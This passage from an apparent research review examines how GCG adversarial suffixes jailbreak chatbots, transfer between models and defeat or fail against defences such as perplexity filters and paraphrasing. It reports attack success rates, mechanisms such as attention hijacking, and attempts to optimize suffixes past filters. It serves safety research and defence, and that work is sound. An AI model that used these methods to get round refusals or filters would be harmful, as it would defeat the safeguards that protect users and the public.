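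Meade and colleagues also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They give the results on both models little weight, because OpenAI may have patched the models against such suffixes or put filters around them. Patching could explain the failure on GPT-4 but not the success on GPT-3.5, which is an exception to their main pattern because they class it as an APO model.

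Universality held up well on AFT models. Suffixes built on 25 AdvBench requests also worked on 25 others, and on requests from other datasets about hate speech, controversial topics and crimes such as tax fraud. On all four AFT models in the main comparison, the mean ΔASR was higher on the new AdvBench requests than on the ones used to build the suffixes. It was clearly lower on the Q-Harm dataset, perhaps partly because that dataset includes questions that no suffix is likely to get a harmful answer to, such as which country the Dutch live in. Meade and colleagues caution that most of the requests were similar in length and style. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) also found that suffixes vary a great deal in how many new requests they work on.

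### APO and AFT models

An AFT model can refuse harmful requests as reliably as an APO model but be much more vulnerable to GCG suffixes. Meade and colleagues made an AFT model, DistilLlama2-7B, by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 2 on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Without a suffix, it gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of requests across five datasets, compared with 1.0% for one of the Starling models. After 100 steps of GCG, the mean ΔASR was 40 or more on DistilLlama2-7B and the other AFT models they tracked, but still zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat and that Starling model.

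This doesn't establish that preference optimization makes a model resistant, because the APO models also differed from the AFT models in their training data, and human attackers had extensively tested several of them. In one controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same dataset, once with fine-tuning and once with DPO. The DPO version was about as vulnerable as the fine-tuned one and broke just as quickly. They suspect that the model or the dataset was too small for DPO to work properly. That may be right, but the one experiment that isolated preference optimization still doesn't support the claim that it makes models resistant.

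System messages, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, also complicate the results. Meade and colleagues gave Llama-2-Chat, Starling and OpenChat a long message telling them to avoid harmful content, but gave Vicuna and Guanaco a neutral one. They single out OpenChat as the model that resists transfer without being an APO model, but it had the safety message. In *HarmBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and models, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues found that Starling-7B complied with 57% of harmful requests with no attack. In the tests by Meade and colleagues, neither Starling model gave a harmful answer to any AdvBench request without a suffix. The two studies used different requests and judges, but the system message may well have contributed to Starling's apparent robustness. It can't explain all the results, since Gemma resisted without a system message and DistilLlama2-7B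 was vulnerable although it was trained with the safety message.

### Direct attacks on Llama 2

The mean of 4.0 on Llama-2-13B-Chat looks hard to reconcile with the 88% that Zou and colleagues reported for Llama-2-7B-Chat. In both cases, the researchers attacked the model directly and tested each suffix on the 25 requests used to build it. But the two experiments used different model sizes, judges, requests and numbers of runs.

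Other measurements help separate these factors. In an appendix to the 2024 version of their paper, Meade and colleagues repeated the attack on the 7B model with refusal-phrase matching. *HarmBench* reports results for GCG suffixes shared across requests, scored by a trained classifier. *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024) also includes the original GCG as a baseline.

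| Test of shared GCG suffixes | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 88% (one suffix) | – |
| Meade and colleagues, repeat of the 2023 test | 50.0% mean, 84.6% best | – |
| Meade and colleagues, main experiment (ΔASR) | – | 4.0 mean |
| *HarmBench* | 21.2% | 11.3% |
| *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* | 26.7% mean | 21.0% mean |

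Model size accounts for some of the gap. The 13B model was harder to attack in both studies that tested the two sizes, but the attack success rate fell by at most about half.

The number of runs probably matters more. When Meade and colleagues repeated the 2023 test, their best suffix came close to the original 88%, but the standard deviation across their three suffixes was 30 percentage points. On 100 new requests, their best suffix reached 59.7% and the mean was 38.0%, compared with 84% for the single suffix of Zou and colleagues. In *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, the baseline results on the 7B model ranged from 0.4% to 55.8%. The original 88% therefore looks like the result of a better run than is typical.

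The choice of judge has a smaller effect. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight automated judges to the same GCG replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while one human annotator's labels gave 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models. Refusal-phrase matching missed 7 of the 48 successes the annotator found and added 27 others, which would raise the overall rate from 4.6% to 6.5%. A later version of Llama-Guard missed only 3 and added 20. This suggests that Meade and colleagues did not lose many real successes by switching to Llama-Guard. However, GCG rarely succeeded in this experiment, and the judges' errors might differ for a stronger attack.

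In their abstract, Meade and colleagues describe APO models as "extremely hard to jailbreak" even by direct attack. That is too strong for Llama-2-7B-Chat, because an attacker can run the search several times and keep the best suffix, and Meade and colleagues' best suffix reached 84.6% in the 2024 appendix. Their narrower point, that a single GCG run on such a model is unreliable, is well supported. They stopped each search after 24 hours, by which time many searches on APO models had found no working suffix. A longer or luckier search might have succeeded, and they say they do not rule out triggers that transfer to APO models.

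### Other measurements of transfer

*HarmBench* (February 2024) reports the kind of transfer that Meade and colleagues did not find. Suffixes built on a mix of Vicuna and the two smaller Llama-2-Chat models succeeded 22.1% of the time on Llama-2-70B-Chat, which complied with 2.8% of the requests without an attack. Its results for commercial models also show why the no-attack rate matters. Transferred suffixes added almost nothing on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, where the success rate was 22.0% with them and about 21% without them. They added more on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the rate rose from 21.3% to 38.9%, and on the later GPT-4 Turbo, where it rose from under 10% to 22.3%.

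Transfer between newer open models is also uneven. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati et al., October 2025) reported that suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than the reverse, though it still calls transferability "empirically well-established". *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein et al., September 2026) tested 2,000 GCG prompts built on 20 open models while evaluating a defence. Without the defence, transferred prompts succeeded 36% of the time on Mistral-7B, the highest rate among the five target models. This rate doesn't exclude requests the model would have answered without a suffix, and Mistral-7B complied with about 46% of the requests in *HarmBench* with no attack. The requests and judging rules differed, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other, but the suffixes may account for only part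 of the 36%. When *AnchorRep* used requests from *HarmBench* instead, with suffixes from five source models, the success rate was 11.8% on Mistral-7B and averaged 5.3% across all five targets.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, published in June 2026, gives the clearest recent contrast between transfer within a model family and transfer to commercial models. The strings from Qwen3-4B almost always failed on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did much better on larger Qwen3 models. Strings built to work across many tasks succeeded 47.5% of the time on their source model, 36.0% on Qwen3-32B and between 22% and 30% on two models with 235 billion parameters. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, they succeeded 7.7% of the time. The researchers tested transfer only in cases where the attack had worked at least once on the source model, so these rates are higher than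 an attacker could expect from an unselected set. The task also differed from a jailbreak, because the agent had to follow an instruction planted in material it was reading. A low rate on GPT-5 is therefore only indirect evidence of how well its refusals would resist a suffix.

Papers that introduce stronger attacks still report transfer to commercial models. *TAO-Attack* (March 2026) reports substantial transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo but low success rates on the other commercial models it covers. *SlotGCG* (June 2026) reports transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two Gemini models, and *SALSA* (November 2026) reports transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. These targets, like GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how the commercial models of late 2026 would respond to a transferred suffix.

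## Why suffixes transfer, and what safety researchers concluded

Most explanations of transfer begin with something the models have in common, and the obvious candidate is their training data.

### Shared training data

In the SNLI experiments, Wallace and colleagues could trace the triggers to the dataset. They ranked the words in its second sentences by their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label:

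$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

PMI is high when a word $w$ appears with a label $c$ more often than chance. "Nobody", the trigger that made one model label nearly every entailment pair a contradiction, ranked highest for that label. Putting another high-PMI word, "tv", in front of the second sentence cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 1.45%, and "naked" cut it to 3.77%. Nothing in the meaning of "tv" implies a contradiction, so the model must have learned the association from the data, and other models trained on the same sentence pairs would probably learn it too.

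Word counts explain less about SQuAD. Wallace and colleagues repeated the analysis with the four words on either side of each answer. "Because" ranked first among the words that come before answers to "why" questions, and it also appears in the "why" trigger. But a "who" trigger contains "how", which never appears in the four words before the answer to a "who" question. They then built twenty triggers for each question type from high-PMI words, and the best of these did only slightly better than the planted answer alone.

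When Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, the triggers fooled BiDAF on all "who", "when" and "where" questions and on 96% of "why" questions. They concluded that the model relies heavily on finding a phrase of the right type in the right surroundings. Swapping the planted answer for another of the same type raised the success rate for three of the four question types. If other SQuAD models rely on the same cues, that would explain why some triggers transferred, but this is an inference from tests on BiDAF.

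In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) studied a trigger that makes GPT-2, which is trained on unlabelled data, produce racist text. They suggested that the trigger works because the model represents the odd string much as it represents racist text. They averaged GPT-2's final-layer activations for each sentence and reduced the averages to fewer dimensions. The trigger was close to the racist sentences used to build it and to other racist sentences, but away from positive sentences about the same racial groups. The trigger also worked unchanged on Meta's OPT-350M, as one would expect if both models represent the string in a similar way.

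The evidence comes from only three triggers, and the other two fit less well. A trigger built to produce anti-vaccination text was also close to sentences in favour of vaccination, and the model's output sometimes supported it. Those two triggers may have captured a topic but not an opinion about it.

Zou and colleagues also used shared data to explain their success on GPT-3.5. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which makes it a rough copy of GPT-3.5. Attacks on image classifiers transfer better between a model and its copy than between independent models. If they are right, Claude 2's attack success rate may be low partly because there was no similar copy of it to build suffixes on. Their explanation would also account for why Meade and colleagues could reproduce transfer to GPT-3.5 but not to Llama 2.

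Zou and colleagues proposed making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to test whether transfer improved. One of their results suggests it might, because suffixes built on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs transferred better than suffixes from the other source models they compared. But they averaged this result over several black-box models, so it doesn't show that copying Claude improves transfer to Claude in particular.

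Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, came closer to running the proposed test, though on open models. They began by measuring how similar 20 models were. For each model, they took its activations on 10,000 harmless prompts and linked every prompt to its 100 nearest neighbours. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the sets of links for two models, their similarity is

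$$\frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}$$

or the share of all the links that the two models have in common. They then tried 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests and asked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. The prediction was never poor for a pair of very similar models. For less similar pairs it was sometimes good and sometimes poor, so similarity seems to be enough for transfer but not necessary.

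In a more direct test, the researchers fine-tuned a model from one family on the answers that a model from another family gave to harmless instructions. In all three pairs tested, the two models became more similar. The largest increase in similarity was between Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 14B, from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model, including GCG suffixes built on it, then transferred better to the model it had imitated.

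This is the best evidence for the explanation Zou and colleagues gave, since the imitating model never saw the other model's answers to harmful requests. It is weaker evidence that similarity, as Angell and colleagues measure it, causes transfer. They acknowledge that transfer and similarity did not rise in step during training, perhaps because they measured similarity at only one layer.

### Inside the model

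Ball and colleagues looked for properties of a suffix that predict where it will work. They built 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. That gave 10,000 suffixes per model, and they tried each suffix on the other 99 requests. They call success on those requests "intra-model transfer", which is the same property that Zou and colleagues call universality.

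Their main measure uses the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. In earlier work that they build on, subtracting this direction from a model's activations made it answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. If $v$ is the refusal direction, $a$ the activation for a request alone and $a_s$ the activation for the request with a suffix, then the "suffix push" is

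$$\Delta = \langle a, v \rangle - \langle a_s, v \rangle$$

In an invented two-dimensional example, $v$ is (1, 0) and a suffix moves the activation from (5, 2) to (2, 3). The push is 5 − 2 = 3. The activation also moves by 1 at right angles to $v$, which Ball and colleagues call the orthogonal shift.

They fitted statistical models to 990,000 pairs of suffixes and new requests for each chatbot. The table converts two of their results into the factor by which the odds of success rise when a property increases by one standard deviation, with each property considered separately.

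| Model | New request more similar to the one the suffix was built for | Larger suffix push |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.9 | 13 |
| Vicuna-13B | 1.1 | 18 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.9 | 35 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.3 | 3.6 |

Similarity between requests hardly matters, so a suffix built for one kind of request is not much more likely to work on others of that kind. The orthogonal shift had smaller and less consistent effects in the analysis that considered all the properties together. On Vicuna, the biggest factor was how far the request already lay along the refusal direction, and requests far along it were much harder to jailbreak.

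The push away from refusal is a good predictor, but it doesn't explain much about why a particular string of tokens works. A model that is about to comply would be expected to have activations further from refusal, so the push may largely be a sign that the suffix has worked.

Ben-Tov and colleagues partly explain why suffixes transfer. They built 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for one request, and defined a suffix's universality as its success rate over 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

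To find out how the suffixes worked, Ben-Tov and colleagues interfered with attention, the part of the network that carries information from one token to later ones. A chat program adds a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the reply. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to those tokens, almost every successful jailbreak failed. Most still failed when the researchers wrote an affirmative opening into the reply, so the suffix does more than make the model say "Sure". When they instead copied the attention outputs at those tokens from successful jailbreaks into failed ones, most of the failed ones succeeded.

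They next measured how much of the attention output at the last of those tokens comes from the suffix. If $y$ is the whole output and $y_{s}$ the suffix's contribution, the suffix's dominance is

$$\frac{\langle y_{s}, y \rangle}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

and the dominance scores of all parts of the prompt add up to 1. GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of other text in the same position, including hand-written jailbreaks, while the harmful request contributed very little. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this "hijacking". More universal suffixes hijacked more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the link was clearest. That is a moderate correlation, and much of the variation in universality must have other causes.

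The two studies are consistent. If a suffix drowns out the request, the model has less information about what the user asked for, so the particular request should matter little. Ball and colleagues found this when they compared similar and dissimilar requests. Subhash and colleagues had found no conclusive sign that a model pays disproportionate attention to trigger tokens, but they were studying a sentiment classifier, where a trigger has no refusal to overcome.

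Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested a defence against hijacking, which weakened the strongest 1% of the attention contributions from the user's message to the fixed tokens. On a set of GCG prompts, the attack success rate fell from 60% to between 9% and 24% on three models, and the models' scores on ordinary tasks fell by at most about two points. An attacker who built new suffixes against the defended model might do better.

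These findings concern universality more than transfer. When Ball and colleagues tested transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the push again predicted success. Suffixes transferred less well from Qwen to Llama, with too few successes to analyse. The similarity measure used by Angell and colleagues can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. A source model that is harder to jailbreak may force the search to find stronger suffixes. But Qwen was also much easier to jailbreak with its own suffixes, so it may just have been the easier target. One pair of models isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

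### Well established but inconsistent

Ball and colleagues regard transfer as well established, which seems to contradict Meade and colleagues. Much of the disagreement comes from what each group means by "transfer". Ball and colleagues count success on new requests as well as on new models, and most of their own data concerns new requests, where the two studies largely agree. Ball and colleagues also cite jailbreaks produced by other methods as evidence of transfer between models.

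Meade and colleagues apply a stricter test, asking whether a trigger works on most other models. Even if it is well established that suffixes sometimes transfer, an attacker with one suffix and one target still has no good reason to expect success. Suffixes rarely transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2, which is an example of the inconsistency that Meade and colleagues describe.

### A tool, a threat or a training flaw

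Wallace and colleagues saw triggers partly as a way to study models. A trigger that works on thousands of texts must exploit a general pattern in the model's behavior, whereas an attack on a single text may exploit some peculiarity of that text. The SNLI triggers revealed a flaw in the data, but the GPT-2 triggers, which Wallace and colleagues describe as nonsensical, were less informative. Chatbot suffixes fall in between. One that Zou and colleagues found contained a recognizable instruction to restate the request, even though the search had started from an arbitrary string. They found others much harder to interpret.

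Jones and colleagues wanted to use the same kind of search for auditing, because an optimizer can look directly for rare failures that a developer testing ordinary prompts could easily miss. An auditor can use such a search to show that a model is unsafe, but as Carlini and colleagues found with ARCA, a failed search is little evidence that the model is safe.

Carlini and colleagues also connected these attacks to concerns about much more capable systems. Some alignment researchers believe that developers will have to align sufficiently advanced models to prevent an existential catastrophe. If they are right, Carlini and colleagues argue, an attack that made such a model misaligned even once would be devastating. A low attack success rate would then offer little protection, because an attacker could keep trying until one attempt worked.

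The argument depends on a condition that Carlini and colleagues don't claim is true. How much harm one successful attack could do also depends on the model's capabilities. The models they attacked gave poor advice and produced toxic text of a kind anyone can find online. Someone also has to carry out the attack, either as the user or by planting text for the model to read, so the argument applies more directly to misuse than to a model that pursues bad goals on its own.

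Meade and colleagues argue more narrowly that fine-tuning on example answers teaches a model to refuse but does little to make it robust, so safety evaluations should include optimized attacks as well as plain harmful requests. Their own imitation of Llama 2 passed the tests with plain requests but failed quickly under attack, which supports including optimized attacks whether or not preference optimization helps.

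Angell and colleagues think the problem lies in how models represent text in general, rather than in safety training alone. Their best argument is that training on harmless answers alone increased transfer. But their experiments measured whether jailbreaks transfer and did not identify the flaw that the jailbreaks exploit. Safety training might also leave the same gaps in two models with similar representations. Better safety training might fix the problem that Meade and colleagues describe, but Angell and colleagues doubt that it can and recommend safeguards outside the model, such as separate classifiers that check inputs and outputs.

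### The comparison with computer vision

Zou and colleagues worried that attacks on chatbots would be as hard to stop as attacks on image classifiers, which still succeeded after about a decade of research. Developers almost never used the best defences for image classifiers, because these took a lot of computation, made the model worse at its ordinary task and usually stopped only a narrow class of attacks. Zou and colleagues took this as a reason to consider alternatives to "repairing" models that can already produce harmful content. Newer models such as Claude 2 were harder to attack, which they acknowledged as some evidence against their worry, but they thought Vicuna's resemblance to GPT-3.5 might make the comparison misleading.

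A GCG suffix is plainly visible and usually gibberish, which could help defenders, whereas an attacker can change an image so slightly that nobody notices. A person typing a suffix into a chatbot has no need to hide it from anyone, so the defense depends on whether software can detect it.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested this with a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model finds too improbable. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the filter computes

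$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

and rejects the prompt if the result is above a threshold. They set the threshold just high enough to let through every AdvBench request without a suffix. Across five models, at most 1% of the GCG prompts passed, and none passed a version that checked the text in short windows.

The filter also rejected 6% of ordinary instructions on average, or 9% with the windowed version, which Jain and colleagues consider too many for a filter used alone. A more basic limitation is that it targets improbable text, so it isn't designed to catch the readable jailbreaks that AutoDAN and human attackers write.

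Zou and colleagues had already argued against relying on detectors. They wrote that detectors had "universally failed" in vision because an attacker could optimize against the detector and the model together. Jain and colleagues tried this on text by adding low perplexity to the goal of the GCG search. As they increased the weight on low perplexity, the suffixes stopped working before most of them could get past the windowed filter. In the most successful variant, about a third got past it. The text filter was therefore harder to defeat than the vision detectors had been, at least with the search methods of 2023.

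It held up better for another defence, in which a second model paraphrases each prompt before the chatbot sees it. This cut the attack success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no attack. But when Jain and colleagues had full access to the paraphrasing model, they found a prompt that made that model repeat an adversarial string exactly. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary prompts by roughly 10% to 15%.

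Jain and colleagues attribute the difference from vision mostly to the amount of computation an attack needs. They estimate that GCG needs 100,000 to a million times as much as an attack on an image classifier. This helps the defender, since even an imperfect filter can raise the computation needed beyond what is practical. It also makes adversarial training harder. This is the strongest known defence in vision, and it involves attacking the model during training and teaching it to respond correctly. Generating enough GCG suffixes for this would have taken too much computation, so Jain and colleagues used attacks written by people instead. The resulting models were about as vulnerable to GCG as before. They add that a much better text optimizer would put language models in roughly the same position as image classifiers.

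Zico Kolter, who co-wrote the GCG paper, still makes the comparison. The 2026 version of his paper with Ball and colleagues, including Avi Schwarzschild, a co-author of the filter study, opens by calling adversarial examples "a fundamental obstacle" to robustness across all kinds of data. This is a general remark, though, and the paper doesn't test whether defences for text have fared as badly as those for images.

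How well filters stop adversarial suffixes may depend largely on whether developers can keep the filters secret. The failures in computer vision that Zou and colleagues had in mind include attacks by people who knew exactly how the detector worked. Jain and colleagues point out that commercial systems such as Apple's Face ID get much of their security from hiding the model's parameters, and a chatbot company can hide its filter in the same way. An attacker would then have to build a suffix against a substitute filter and hope that it transferred to the hidden one. Jain and colleagues left open whether it would.
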